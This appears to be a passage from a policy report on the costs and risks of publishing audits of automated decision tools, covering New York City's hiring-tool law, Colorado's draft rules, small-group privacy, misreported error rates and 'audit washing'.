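Businesses object to the cost of such rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no estimate of what its draft rules would cost. The law those rules implement does not require error rates by group. In the specimen, the main expense is the 2,000 random checks, which at 90 minutes each would take 3,000 hours, or nearly a year's work for two investigators. A smaller agency could do fewer checks and publish wider intervals, and most of the other figures come from records it already keeps.

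Publication can also discourage employers from using hiring tools. Some New York employers have stopped using them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Applicants are worse off if the recruiters who replace a tool are more biased than it was. The law does not require audits of decisions people make without a tool, so the required audits cannot show whether this has happened. Cities and employers could measure bias in both kinds of decisions, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers.

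Detailed tables can expose individuals. If all four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men in New York's example had scored below the median, anyone who knew that one of them had applied would have learned his result. An auditor can merge small groups or withhold their figures, but readers can often recover a single missing number by subtracting the others from the total. Withholding also affects the smallest groups most. In the 13 early New York reports, a fifth of the impact ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. Combining several years of data would let auditors publish more of these figures safely.

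Readers may also misunderstand the numbers. Early news stories said that New York's law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law sets no pass mark. A journalist could divide the specimen's 650 by 1,000 and report a false positive rate of 65%, much as one article did with the subway scanners. That article was about a very short set of figures, so keeping a report short doesn't prevent the mistake. Putting the main rates on one page, each with a sentence on who is in the denominator, would help more than brevity.

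False assurance is harder to prevent. Gerchick and colleagues cite concerns about "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to make a questionable system look acceptable, and about auditors who pick the data or model version with the best results. New York City bars people from auditing a tool if they helped develop it or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected that the law defines the impact ratio but not what counts as an adequate audit.

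Companies could make selective reporting harder by setting the groups, period and threshold before seeing any results, and by keeping old reports online. Gerchick and colleagues found that some New York audits disappeared when newer ones replaced them at the same web address. These steps don't help if people read a border agency's accurate report on how often its lie detector flags each nationality and conclude that someone has tested whether the detector works. The agency should state on the first page that nobody knows how often the detector accuses honest travellers.
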